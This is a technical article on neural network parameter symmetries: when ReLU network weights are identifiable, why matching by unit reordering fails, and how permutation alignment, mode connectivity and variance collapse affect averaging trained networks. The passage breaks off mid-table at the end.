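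In experiments, the algorithm recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers very accurately, including networks trained on MNIST. It also recovered second layers, except for a small fraction of the weights. The networks were small, with most layers only 10 units wide. The method also needs exact outputs and fails when noise is added to them, which seriously limits its use for comparing independently trained networks, because their outputs agree only approximately.

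### Identical functions with weights that do not match

In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) interpret this result more narrowly, as proving uniqueness only among networks that meet the conditions. They also note that it can leave the signs in the last hidden layer undetermined.

The sign problem can arise in a very small network. The following two functions each come from a network with two inputs, three hidden ReLU units and outgoing weights of 1:

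$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x_1) + \text{ReLU}(x_2) + \text{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2)$$

$$g(x) = \text{ReLU}(-x_1) + \text{ReLU}(-x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$$

For any number $u$, ReLU($u$) − ReLU($-u$) = $u$. Therefore $f - g = x_1 + x_2 - (x_1 + x_2) = 0$, so the two networks agree on every input. On the input (1, 1), the hidden activations are 1, 1 and 0 in the first network and 0, 0 and 2 in the second, and both networks output 2.

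The weight error between these networks is 16. The best of the six possible orderings reduces it to 4, and rescaling can't remove the rest, because no unit in one network has incoming weights that point in the same direction as those of a unit in the other. Neither network has a redundant unit, since each unit produces one of the function's three folds. So two networks without redundant units can have identical outputs everywhere and still not match under reordering and rescaling. In *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) also constructed functions for which these symmetries do not connect all the weights that produce them.

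The example depends on an exact cancellation, which almost any small change to the weights would destroy. Grillo and Montúfar excluded such coincidences and proved that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has some identifiable weights. These weights form an open set, so they stay identifiable after any small enough change.

The theorem also shows that the number of independent ways an architecture's function can vary equals its number of weights and biases minus its number of hidden units. An MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 512 units has 932,362 weights and biases and 1,536 hidden units, so its function can vary in 930,826 independent ways. The difference is due entirely to scaling. Reordering the hidden units doesn't reduce the count, because it only moves the weights between separate points in weight space.

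However, the same architecture can have an open set of weights that are not identifiable, even when no unit can be removed. Grillo and Montúfar proved this for networks with at least two hidden layers, at least two units in every layer and at least four in the last hidden layer. Their construction includes two units in the last hidden layer that are always on, so ReLU never alters their values and they behave like a small linear layer. One can replace them with two different mixtures of the same signals and adjust the outgoing weights to compensate, provided that both mixtures stay positive.

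How much of weight space is identifiable remains an open question. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) estimated the probability that a network with random starting weights has no symmetries beyond reordering and scaling. This probability fell towards 0 as the number of layers increased and rose towards 1 as the width and the number of inputs increased. These estimates don't directly apply to trained networks, whose weights are no longer random.

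Zhang and Bölcskei have since characterised every symmetry of ReLU networks on inputs between 0 and 1, apart from some degenerate cases. Some of these symmetries involve several layers at once, and some change the architecture. For example, ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − $x$)) and ReLU($x$) − ReLU($x$ − 1) are the same function, but the first uses two hidden layers and the second uses one. They translate networks into formulas of a many-valued logic, in which truth values range from 0 to 1. Two networks compute the same function exactly when the axioms of that logic can turn one formula into the other. This doesn't provide a practical way to align two large networks, and the intermediate steps of a derivation need not correspond to networks.

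### Recovering the weights by training copies

In *Expand-and-Cluster*, Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2024) recover a network's weights without tracing folds. Their method works for all the common activation functions. They train student networks to reproduce the target network's outputs, then look for what the students have in common.

Students the same size as the target usually get stuck. For one target with four inputs and four hidden units, none of 20 students with four hidden units reached zero error. Larger students did much better, but they contain units that the target lacks. The method therefore makes the students several times wider than the target (the "expand" step) and later removes the extra units (the "cluster" step).

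Once the students are trained, the algorithm groups the first-layer units from all of them by the similarity of their incoming weights. For ReLU, it compares only the directions of the weights, since their scale is arbitrary. A unit that copies part of the target should appear in many students, while redundant units should differ between students. The algorithm therefore discards small or loosely aligned groups and keeps one unit from each remaining group. It then trains new students on the outputs of the recovered layer to find the next layer, and finally fine-tunes all the weights together.

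A student that reproduces the target's outputs can contain several kinds of unit besides straightforward copies:

| Kind of unit | Weights | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Several units share the incoming weights and bias of one target unit | Their outgoing weights add up to the target unit's |
| Zero | Several units share the same arbitrary incoming weights and bias | Their outgoing weights cancel |
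| Constant | All incoming weights are zero | A fixed amount, which later biases can absorb |
| Linear | Units have the same or exactly opposite incoming weights and biases | A linear function, as in ReLU($u$) − ReLU($-u$) = $u$ |
| Off-bound | The unit's boundary lies outside the range of its inputs | Often a constant or linear function |

Off-bound units appear when the students' error is close to zero but not exactly zero, which is the normal situation in practice.

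Martinelli and colleagues first tested the method on 150 small artificial targets designed to be difficult. With students four times as wide as the target, it recovered 118 of the 150 targets with essentially no error. In 111 of these cases it also found the correct number of hidden units, and in the other seven it found at most four too many.

They then recovered image classifiers with one hidden layer. For a tanh network with 128 hidden units trained on MNIST, the result had 4% too many units, and the recovered weights pointed in almost exactly the right directions (an average cosine distance of 0.00013, where 0 is perfect). A 64-unit ReLU network came out 12% too large when trained on MNIST and 92% too large when trained on CIFAR-10, both above the excess of less than 10% stated in the paper's abstract. For a network with three hidden layers of 30 units each, the recovered layers had 30,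 30 and 34 units.

This is good evidence that close enough agreement in outputs can force agreement in weights, because the students started from different random weights and still converged on the same units. But they learned from the target's full numerical outputs until almost no error remained, whereas two classifiers trained separately on labels are not trained to match each other's outputs. Martinelli and colleagues also found that a student's higher layers align with the target's only when the error is prohibitively low, so they recover the network one layer at a time. Even a student trained to imitate the target can therefore match its outputs closely while the weights in its higher layers still differ.

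### How trained networks fall short of the conditions

Researchers can only check agreement on a finite set of inputs. Some pixels at the edges of MNIST images are black in every training image, so the weights from those pixels always multiply zero and could have any value without affecting the outputs on those images. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) generalize this in *Not all solutions are created equal*: one can add anything to the first layer's weights along input directions that never occur in the data. Such a change is not a symmetry, because it changes the output for inputs that do contain those directions.

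A proof may not require two networks to agree on every possible input. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) cites a theorem with conditions under which agreement on part of the input space is enough for ReLU networks. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) studies when test inputs can identify a network's function if researchers also record its hidden activations. But a standard test set, chosen to measure accuracy, may not meet such conditions.

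Redundant units are easy to add to a trained network. Braun and colleagues inserted units with arbitrary incoming weights and zero outgoing weights into ReLU networks. They also duplicated existing units and halved the outgoing weights of both copies. Neither change affects the output on any input, but the first can move the network's weights arbitrarily far from another network's. Networks are normally larger than their task requires, so training may well leave some redundant units too.

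Linear layers create a much larger freedom. If a network computes $y = W_2 W_1 x$ with no activation function in between, one can choose any invertible matrix $Q$ and set

$$W_1' = Q W_1, \qquad W_2' = W_2 Q^{-1}.$$

The product $W_2' W_1'$ is unchanged, so the outputs are the same, but the hidden activations change from $h$ to $Qh$. With a ReLU between the layers, the outputs would normally change, because mixing units changes which values are negative. For 512 hidden units, $Q$ has 262,144 adjustable entries, whereas scaling provides only 512 factors. A search over reorderings of the units covers almost none of the possible choices of $Q$.

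Braun and colleagues worked out all the optimal solutions of two-layer linear networks, including those with unused hidden directions. These solutions vary so much that the researchers could choose weights whose hidden activations, plotted as points, formed an elephant, while the network still solved its task perfectly.

They similarly made the activations of a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units, trained on MNIST, look like two elephants across 1,024 images. This preserved only the predicted class of each training image, which is much weaker than preserving the outputs. But changes that preserved the function exactly were also enough to hide the similarities between images of the same digit.

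Small weights reduce the freedom. Let $U S V^\top$ be the singular value decomposition of the smallest overall map $W_2 W_1$ that solves the task. Among all the solutions, those with the smallest total squared weights have the form

$$W_1 = R\sqrt{S}\,V^\top, \qquad W_2 = U\sqrt{S}\,R^\top,$$

where the columns of $R$ are at right angles to each other and have length 1. The only remaining choice is $R$, which rotates or reflects the hidden activations. Any two such networks therefore place two given inputs the same distance apart in their hidden layers. Training that favours small weights could bring networks closer to this form, but reordering the units still can't undo a general rotation.

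*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that, under standard assumptions that rule out degenerate cases, the final-layer activations of two models with identical behaviour differ only by an invertible linear map plus a shift. This guarantees a correspondence between whole layers, but not between individual units.

### Four possible causes of a failed match

If two networks agree on every input, have no redundant units, and have no symmetries beyond those in the search, then a perfect match exists and a successful search will find it. So if the networks agree on a test set but the matching fails, at least one of the following must be true:

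- **The functions differ on other inputs.** Testing on unusual inputs may reveal this. When Braun and colleagues changed MNIST networks only along input directions missing from the data, the changes did no harm on clean test images but increased the error once the inputs contained noise.
- **At least one network has redundant units.** Researchers can look for them by deleting units, or merging those with the same incoming weights, and checking whether the outputs change.
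- **The search covered too few symmetries.** This is what goes wrong with $f$ and $g$, where checking all six orderings still leaves a weight error of 4. Repeating the search with a larger family of changes, such as rotations where the architecture allows them, can show whether this is the cause.
- **The search missed a match that exists.** Running it on a shuffled copy of one network is a basic check. If another method finds a closer match under the same symmetries, the original search was at fault.

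The four causes already cover differences in mechanism. If two networks use different methods but agree on every input, changing one network's weights into the other's is a symmetry that the search did not include. If the methods give different outputs on some input, the networks compute different functions.

For independently trained networks, the first cause is almost always present to some degree. Bhojanapalli's group trained classifiers that sometimes gave different answers even on ordinary photographs. The theorems above assume exact equality and set no limit on how far apart the weights can be when two functions are only approximately equal. The weights of such networks therefore shouldn't be expected to match exactly, and experiments usually test for something weaker, such as whether a network built from the average of their weights still works.

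## What it means for two optima to be disconnected

Even when a good match between two networks exists, a search can stop at an optimum that is disconnected from it. Weight error alone can't cause this. Suppose that network A stays fixed and B's weights $w$ can take any values. The weight error $\lVert w - \Theta_A \rVert^2$ then has a single minimum, at $w = \Theta_A$. The error is *convex*, meaning that between any two points it never rises above the straight line joining their values, so it can't have two disconnected minima. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 removes a fifth of the remaining difference at each step, from any starting point, so B converges to a copy of A.

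This works for every network B, even an untrained one, so it provides no information about B. To learn about B, researchers have to restrict the search or add another error to the objective, and separate optima come from these changes. If $w$ must be a reordering of B's units, the only candidates are separate points. If $w$ must also give a low activation or output error, the objective is generally no longer convex, because those errors depend on products of weights in successive layers and on which ReLU units are active.

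### Three meanings of "disconnected"

In a search over reorderings, an optimum is cut off when none of the moves the algorithm tries leads to a better ordering. Weight matching got stuck like this in the earlier example with two hidden layers. An algorithm that could swap the units of both layers at once would have found a better ordering, so whether a search gets stuck depends partly on which moves it can make.

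When the weights can vary continuously, researchers usually measure the loss along the straight line between two solutions. A loss barrier on that line means that a network built from some weighted average of their weights performs worse than either original.

In the strictest sense, two optima are disconnected if every continuous path between them, however curved, passes through high loss. The *sublevel set* for a chosen loss level contains all the weights with a loss at or below that level, and two solutions are connected at that level if a continuous path joins them without leaving the set. The level has to be stated because any two solutions are connected at a high enough one.

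If no low-loss path connects two optima, the straight line between them must have a barrier. But a barrier on the straight line doesn't rule out a curved low-loss path, and neither fact is enough to determine whether a search over reorderings will get stuck.

### An example with two weights

Let the input $x$ be −1 or 1 with equal chance, and let the target be $|x|$, which is always 1. The network has two hidden units and two adjustable weights:

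$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_1 x) + \text{ReLU}(w_2 x).$$

The loss is the average squared error over the two inputs:

$$\tfrac12\big(\text{ReLU}(w_1)+\text{ReLU}(w_2)-1\big)^2 + \tfrac12\big(\text{ReLU}(-w_1)+\text{ReLU}(-w_2)-1\big)^2.$$

A unit with a positive weight responds only to $x = 1$, and a unit with a negative weight responds only to $x = -1$. A perfect fit needs one of each, so the only perfect fits are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). These are the same network with its two units swapped, so a search over the two possible orderings finds an exact match.

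The straight line between the two fits passes through (0, 0), where the network outputs 0 for both inputs and the loss is 1. A curved path can have a lower peak loss, but the peak is still at least 0.5, because $w_1$ has to go from 1 to −1 and must equal 0 at some point. There, only the second unit can respond, and only to one of the two inputs. The network outputs 0 for the other input, which contributes 0.5 to the loss.

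Every path therefore has a loss of at least 0.5 somewhere. The loss never exceeds 0.5 on the path from (1, −1) through (0, −1) and (−1, 0) to (−1, 1), so 0.5 is the lowest possible peak. Making the outgoing weights adjustable wouldn't help, because $w_1$ would still have to cross 0.

A third unit changes the result. If its weight starts at 0, the following path joins the two fits:

$$(1,-1,0) \to (0,-1,1) \to (-1,0,1) \to (-1,1,0).$$

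On every leg the positive weights add up to 1 and the negative weights add up to −1, so the loss stays at exactly 0. The spare unit lets the other two exchange their weights by temporarily holding one of them. The perfect fits of the three-unit network form a closed loop of six straight segments, whose corners are the six orderings of (1, −1, 0).

The straight line from (1, −1, 0) to (−1, 1, 0) still passes through (0, 0, 0), where the loss is 1. The extra unit creates a low-loss path but leaves the straight-line barrier as high as before.

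Freeman and Bruna (2016), in *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization*, gave a similar example with two clusters of points in a plane and two ReLU units. Swapping the units again gives a second good solution, and the loss reaches at least 1/2 somewhere on every path between the two. They also argue that adversarially chosen data can create this problem for any ReLU architecture, for instance when the targets are the outputs of one particular network. No guarantee of connectedness can therefore hold for every architecture and every dataset.

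### How spare units join equivalent solutions

A short argument by Nguyen (2021), in *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, shows that the two-weight example is not a freak case. Take a network with one hidden layer that fits its training data perfectly, and suppose that $k$ of the training targets are linearly independent, where $k$ is the number of hidden units. This requires at least as many outputs as hidden units. Let $F$ be the square table of hidden activations on those $k$ examples, $W$ the outgoing weights and $Y$ the $k$ targets. A perfect fit means that

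$$F W = Y.$$

Since the rows of $Y$ are independent, $F$ must be invertible, so its determinant isn't zero. Swapping two hidden units swaps two columns of $F$, which reverses the sign of the determinant. Any continuous path from the original network to the swapped one must pass through a point where the determinant is zero, and the network can't fit the data perfectly there. The two equivalent copies therefore lie in separate pieces of the set of perfect fits.

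*Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) shows how extra units connect solutions that differ only in the order of their hidden units. The paper starts with the smallest network that can reach zero loss and assumes that its solution is unique apart from reordering. If the network has hidden layers of $r_1, r_2, \dots$ units, its zero-loss solutions are $r_1! \times r_2! \times \cdots$ isolated points. Adding one unit to every hidden layer is enough to join them all into a single connected set.

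The path that swaps two units works for any activation function:

1. Start with a spare unit whose outgoing weights are zero, and change its incoming weights until they equal those of the unit to be moved. The output stays the same because nothing downstream uses the spare unit.
2. Transfer the outgoing weights gradually from the original unit to the spare one, keeping their sum constant. The two units have identical activations, so the output again stays the same.
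3. The original unit is now the spare one, and its incoming weights are free to change.

Repeating these steps can produce any ordering. The resulting set has many flat pieces. Şimşek and colleagues count 12 pieces when a minimal network of two hidden units is enlarged to three, and 60 when a minimal network of three is enlarged to four.

Their full description of the set excludes ReLU, whose scaling symmetry adds further solutions. For certain smooth activation functions, they also proved that the set contains every perfect fit, but this requires infinitely many training examples covering the whole input space. A finite dataset can allow other solutions, and they cite an earlier construction in which wide ReLU networks have isolated perfect fits. The theorem therefore guarantees a path between reordered copies of one network, but not between every pair of networks that fit the same photographs.

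A connected set of solutions can also be hard for training to find. Şimşek's group trained networks to imitate a target with four hidden units, using 50 random starts for each width. Networks with five hidden units reached zero loss from only a fraction of the starts, while networks with 45 always reached it. The group explains this with saddle points, where the slope is zero but some directions still lead downhill. Symmetry creates families of these points, which far outnumber the pieces of the solution set when a network has only a few spare units, but are far outnumbered by them when it has many.

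Connecting all solutions, rather than just the copies of one, takes a much wider network. Nguyen proved that every sublevel set is connected if the first hidden layer has more units than there are training examples and each later layer is narrower than the one before. The proof again depends on a spare unit. With $N$ examples and $N+1$ units, at least one unit's activations are a combination of the others', so the others can replace its contribution and its incoming weights can then change without changing the loss. To meet this condition on the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, the first layer would need at least 50,001 units. The theorem covers leaky ReLU, which gives negative inputs a small slope instead of setting them to zero, but not ordinary ReLU.

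### How fast barriers shrink with width

Good solutions in narrower networks can still be nearly connected. Freeman and Bruna proved that in ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a penalty on large weights, a path joins any two good solutions with only a small rise in loss along it, and that the rise shrinks as the layer widens. Starting from one solution, the path merges units whose incoming weights point in almost the same direction, which frees some units. The freed units then form a small reference network, and the outgoing weights shift to it. A path built the same way from the other solution reaches the same reference network, so the two halves meet.

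Baturin (2026), in *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks*, calculated how fast the rise must shrink. The networks have $n$ inputs, $m$ hidden units and no biases. Each unit's list of incoming weights has a length of at most 1, and the objective penalises the size of the outgoing weights. For a fixed loss level above the best achievable one, the lowest possible peak between any two solutions exceeds that level by at most a constant times

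$$m^{-1/(n-1)} \quad \text{for } n \ge 2.$$

The bound weakens to $m^{-1/(n+1)}$ close to the best achievable loss. With a single input, as in the absolute-value example, the excess is exactly zero when there are four or more hidden units. Each unit then responds either to positive or to negative inputs, so two active units can compute the network's whole function and the others are not needed.

The bound is useful only for networks with few inputs. With three inputs, making the layer four times wider halves the bound. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, halving it would require about $5 \times 10^{235}$ times as many units. Real barriers may shrink much faster with width, but this theorem can't prove it.

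Baturin also compared paths between trained networks with one, two or four inputs. For the 720 pairs with at least 16 hidden units, the better of two constructed paths never rose more than 0.000017 above the chosen level. The straight lines rose by 0.003 to 0.096, with a median of 0.048, which is large compared with the best objective values of about 0.01 to 0.12. The lines joined the networks without reordering their units, and reordering might have lowered some of the barriers. Still, the results show that trained networks can have a substantial barrier on the straight line between them even when a bent path connects them almost perfectly.

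### Barriers that come from continuous symmetries

Reordering neurons is a discrete change, but scaling and the linear changes described in the previous section are continuous. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) uses continuous symmetries to count the separate pieces of a solution set. For a network of $l$ square layers with no activation functions, and data that require every layer to be invertible, the perfect fits form exactly $2^{l-1}$ pieces, however wide the layers are.

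The reason resembles Nguyen's argument. Applying a suitable invertible matrix $Q$ at each of the $l-1$ hidden layers turns any perfect fit into any other. The determinant of $Q$ can't change sign continuously without reaching zero, where $Q$ stops being invertible, so each hidden layer doubles the number of pieces. Swapping two units applies a matrix with determinant −1, so if each hidden layer has at least two units, reordering can move a solution into any other piece. After reordering, all the solutions are therefore connected, although the path between two of them may be curved.

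The architecture also affects how many pieces the solutions form. Suppose a network has three linear layers with one weight each, an input of 1 and a target of 1. A perfect fit requires $w_3 w_2 w_1 = 1$. Each pair of non-zero $w_1$ and $w_2$ determines $w_3$, so the solutions form four pieces, one for each quadrant of the $(w_1, w_2)$ plane. A skip connection around the first two layers changes the condition to $w_3(w_2 w_1 + 1) = 1$. Then $w_1$ and $w_2$ can take any values except those on the curve $w_1 w_2 = -1$, which divides the plane into three regions, so the solutions form three pieces.

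Scaling can create an arbitrarily high barrier on a straight line even when a zero-loss path exists. Take a single ReLU unit with incoming weight $a$, outgoing weight $b$, an input of 1 and a target of 1. The perfect fits are all the pairs $(c, 1/c)$ with $c > 0$, which form one unbroken curve. On the straight line from (1, 1) to $(c, 1/c)$, the network at the midpoint outputs

$$\frac{1+c}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + 1/c}{2} = \frac{2 + c + 1/c}{4}.$$

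For $c = 10$, the output is about 3.0 instead of 1, and the squared error is about 4.1. For $c = 100$, the squared error is about 600. The two endpoints compute the same function, so these barriers come entirely from the choice of scale.

Zhao and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in deep networks with a scaling symmetry between the last two layers. Reordering the units between those layers doesn't prevent it, although their proof doesn't consider reordering the other layers as well. Limiting the size of the weights also limits the height of the barrier between scaled copies of one network. If the connecting curve is a single gentle arc with curvature at most $\kappa$ and endpoints a distance $d$ apart, the straight line between them stays within about $\kappa d^2/8$ of the low-loss set. A straight-line test is therefore more informative if researchers first put both networks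 on a common scale.

### Solutions that training keeps apart

A low-loss path may exist in weight space even though gradient descent could never follow it. In *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks*, Nurisso, Leroy and colleagues (2026) study gradient flow, an idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Scaling a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights in opposite directions leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component in that direction. It follows that for every hidden unit, the quantity

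$$c = \sum (\text{incoming weights})^2 - \sum (\text{outgoing weights})^2$$

stays the same throughout training.

Suppose a unit starts with one incoming weight of 1 and one outgoing weight of 2, so $c = 1 - 4 = -3$. The square of the outgoing weight must then stay at least 3, so the weight can never reach zero or become negative, even if the task needs it to be negative. If the two starting values are swapped, $c$ is 3 and the outgoing weight can change sign.

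The restriction applies only to bottlenecks, which are units with a single incoming or a single outgoing connection. An ordinary multilayer network with several inputs, several outputs and several units in each hidden layer has no bottlenecks, and Nurisso and colleagues proved that the space it can reach under these conservation laws is connected. But if the network has one output, as many two-way classifiers do, every unit in the last hidden layer is a bottleneck. The space is then disconnected if any of those units starts with a negative $c$.

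One test of the theory used a network with three hidden units that had to learn a negative output. The theory predicted that training would succeed only if one particular weight started above $\sqrt{2}$. Training failed when that weight started at 1 and succeeded when it started at $\sqrt{3}$.

This could produce solutions that no reordering can match. If all the units in the last hidden layer start with a negative $c$, the number of units with positive outgoing weights never changes. Reordering and positive scaling don't change that number either, so two runs that start with different numbers can't end at matching weights. In practice, the conservation laws hold only approximately because training takes finite steps, and they don't hold under weight penalties or optimisers such as Adam.

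The choice of optimiser can also separate solutions. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models, with the newer Muon. If training converges, AdamW's solution satisfies a limit on the size of each weight, while Muon's satisfies a limit on the largest singular value of each weight matrix. For each limit, they studied all the perfect fits that satisfy it, including any that the corresponding optimiser converges to.

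For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, they proved that each optimiser's set is connected if the layer is wide enough. The AdamW and Muon sets then lie inside one larger connected set of perfect fits, but they may not touch. If they don't, any path between them must pass through solutions that satisfy neither optimiser's limit. Zhang and colleagues also found bent paths with low loss between small language models trained with different optimisers.

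With only two hidden units, the separation can be complete. Their construction uses pairs of opposite inputs, which extends the absolute-value example to more dimensions. A simple version has four inputs, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a target of 1 for each. Two different networks fit all four:

$$|x_1 + x_2| = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \text{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2)$$

$$|x_1 - x_2| = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(-x_1 + x_2)$$

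In the first network, one unit responds to both (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the second, (1, 0) shares a unit with (0, −1) instead. Moving from one arrangement to the other requires some weight to cross zero. When it does, one unit gives 0 for both members of an opposite pair, and the other unit can respond to only one. Half the sum of the squared errors is then at least 1/2. Zhang's group chose less symmetrical inputs, for which AdamW's limit permits one arrangement and Muon's permits another.

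Unlike the two fits in the absolute-value example, these networks compute different functions. On the input (1, 1), the first outputs 2 and the second outputs 0. Yet a third unit would join them too:

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output on (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | 2 |
| (1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (0, 1) | 2 |
| (1, −1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

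The loss on the four training inputs stays at exactly 0 along the straight line from each row to the next, while the output on (1, 1) falls from 2 to 0. So a zero-loss path can connect two networks that compute different functions, even though two equivalent copies may have no low-loss path between them.

### Two perfect classifiers that no reordering joins

In the examples of reordered copies so far, reordering the units of one copy makes its weights match the other's exactly. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed two classifiers for which no reordering removes the barrier on the straight line between their weights. The inputs are points with $x_1$ and $x_2$ both between −1 and 1, and a point belongs to the positive class if $x_1 < 0$ and $x_2 > 0$. Each network has two hidden layers of two ReLU units and predicts the positive class when its output is at least 0. The table gives all the non-zero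 weights and biases, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the activations in the first hidden layer and $g_1$ and $g_2$ are those in the second.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | ReLU(−$x_1$ + 1) | ReLU($x_1$) |
| $h_2$ | ReLU(−$x_2$) | ReLU($x_2$ + 1) |
| $g_1$ | ReLU(−$h_1$ + 1) | ReLU($h_1$) |
| $g_2$ | ReLU($h_2$) | ReLU(−$h_2$ + 1) |
| Output | −$g_1$ − $g_2$ | −$g_1$ − $g_2$ |

Network A tests $x_2$ in its first layer. It passes $x_1$ through that layer in the form $1 - x_1$, which is never negative in the square, and tests it in the second layer. Network B does the two tests in the opposite order. Everywhere in the square, both networks output

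$$-\text{ReLU}(x_1) - \text{ReLU}(-x_2),$$

so they agree exactly, and both classify every point correctly apart from ties on the boundary.

Each hidden layer has two possible orders, which gives four versions of B to compare with A:

| Layers of B reordered | Weight error | Output of the averaged network |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | −1 everywhere |
| First only | 10 | −ReLU($x_1 - x_2$) |
| Second only | 14 | −1 everywhere |
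| Both | 4 | −ReLU($x_1 - x_2$) |

All four averages classify only 75% of the square correctly. Two of them never predict the positive class. The other two predict it whenever $x_2 \ge x_1$, which covers the positive quarter of the square and another quarter that is negative.

Weight matching would reorder both layers, since this gives the smallest error. The second layers then agree exactly, and the remaining error of 4 is all in the weights from the inputs. But the first unit computes $1 - x_1$ in A and $1 + x_2$ in B, so averaging them mixes two different tests. The search covers too few symmetries, because reordering units within layers cannot move a test from one layer to another.

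The example rules out straight lines only, and its weights were chosen by hand. In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that the hidden units of most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent can be reordered so that no barrier remains on the straight lines between the solutions. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that their own example is compatible with this conjecture because it doesn't come from training. They take it as evidence that straight-line connections between trained networks, where they occur, depend on which solutions the training algorithm tends to find and not just on the architecture.

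They also believe the same trick would work inside larger networks, such as residual networks where different layers do nothing. It would be much harder to detect there, because nobody could check every ordering, whereas here there are only four.

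## Experiments that align trained networks by reordering units

Two classifiers can be built by hand so that no reordering joins them, but ordinarily trained networks might be easier to join. In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured that reordering usually removes the barriers on the straight lines between such networks. The formal version covers most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent, and only for networks above some unspecified minimum width.

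The conjecture ignores scaling because Entezari and colleagues expected separate runs to end at similar scales, since gradient descent tends to balance a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. Gradient descent does not favour one ordering of the units over another.

The group first measured barriers on the training data without reordering any units. In the table, the MLP has one hidden layer of 1,024 units, and the shallow network has two convolutional layers. SVHN is a set of house-number photographs, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories.

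| Network | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Shallow convolutional network | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| VGG16 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| ResNet18 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The values for the two deep networks are close to the error rate of random guessing, which is 90% with ten categories and 99% with 100, so averaging seems to have destroyed their ability to classify. Adding layers to the MLP also made its barrier rise quickly. As width increased, the barrier grew until the network was just big enough to fit the training data, and then shrank.

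The evidence for the conjecture was mostly indirect, because nobody can search all the orderings. Entezari's group shuffled the units of a single trained network and measured the barriers between the shuffled copies. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, these barriers resembled the ones between independent runs, as expected if independent runs were shuffled versions of the same solution. But Ainsworth and colleagues pointed out that both kinds of pair would also have high barriers if no reordering could join the independent solutions. A direct search by trial and error took days and removed the barrier only for wide MLPs on MNIST. The accompanying proof covered untrained, randomly initialised networks with one hidden layer.

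### Git Re-Basin

The matching methods in *Git Re-Basin* were fast enough to test the conjecture directly. The paper matched pairs of independently trained networks and measured the loss along the straight line between their matched weights.

On MNIST, two MLPs with three hidden layers of 512 units had a substantial barrier between them before reordering and essentially none afterward, with any of the three methods. On CIFAR-10, VGG-16 and ResNet20 networks of normal width still had barriers after reordering. The barriers were smaller in wider networks and reached zero for very wide ResNet20s, which nobody had achieved before with independently trained ResNets. On ImageNet, reordering reduced the barrier between two ResNet50s of normal width by 67%.

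Matching failed on untrained networks, and the barriers between matched networks disappeared only gradually during training. The group also reported less predictable failures, including with VGG networks trained on MNIST. Success with MLPs on MNIST depended on the training settings, and matching failed when the learning rate was too low with stochastic gradient descent or too high with Adam.

A failure to join two networks may mean only that the search missed a good ordering of their units, so the group considers the conjecture essentially impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width. The group also noted that narrow networks have similar training curves even though nobody could join them, so they may share something other than a matching of individual units.

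The barrier measures only loss, so even when alignment reduces it to zero, the networks along the line between two aligned networks can still behave differently from the originals. When the group aligned and averaged five MNIST networks at once, the average had a test loss of 0.073, compared with 0.129 for a typical original. Its accuracy was slightly lower, at 98.3% instead of 98.6%, and its training loss was 0.014 instead of zero. The test loss fell despite the additional mistakes because the averaged network's confidence matched its accuracy better.

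### Variance collapse

The CIFAR-10 result seemed to contradict earlier work. A more flexible matching method, which can pair one unit with a weighted mixture of several, had left a gap of 16 percentage points between ResNet18 networks and their average. In *REPAIR*, Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) traced the difference to an effect inside the averaged network that they called *variance collapse*.

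Consider one unit in the first hidden layer. Before the non-linearity, its value is a weighted sum of the inputs, so in the averaged network it is exactly the mean of the values $X_A$ and $X_B$ in the two originals. If both have variance $v$ across the data, and their correlation is $\rho$, then

$$\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac{X_A + X_B}{2}\right) = \frac{1+\rho}{2}\,v.$$

When two units match perfectly, their correlation $\rho$ is 1 and averaging them leaves the variance unchanged. But Jordan and colleagues found that the correlation between paired units was typically only about 0.4, even after matching, so the averaged unit keeps about 70% of the variance.

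The formula is exact only for the first layer, but the loss of variance appears to build up with depth. If every layer kept 70% of the variance, less than 3% would remain after ten layers. In practice, the variance fell more than tenfold by the final layers of averaged VGG and ResNet50 networks, and almost to zero in an MLP with 35 layers. Once the activations barely change from one image to the next, the network can no longer distinguish the images.

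REPAIR corrects this by rescaling and shifting each unit's value so that its mean and standard deviation equal the averages of the unit's means and standard deviations in the two original networks. For the unit above, this means multiplying by $1/\sqrt{0.7}$, or about 1.2. The method runs about 5,000 training examples through the averaged network to calculate the corrections, then builds them into the network's weights and biases. The table shows the accuracy of averaged networks whose units the group had already matched.

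| Network and data | Before REPAIR | After REPAIR |
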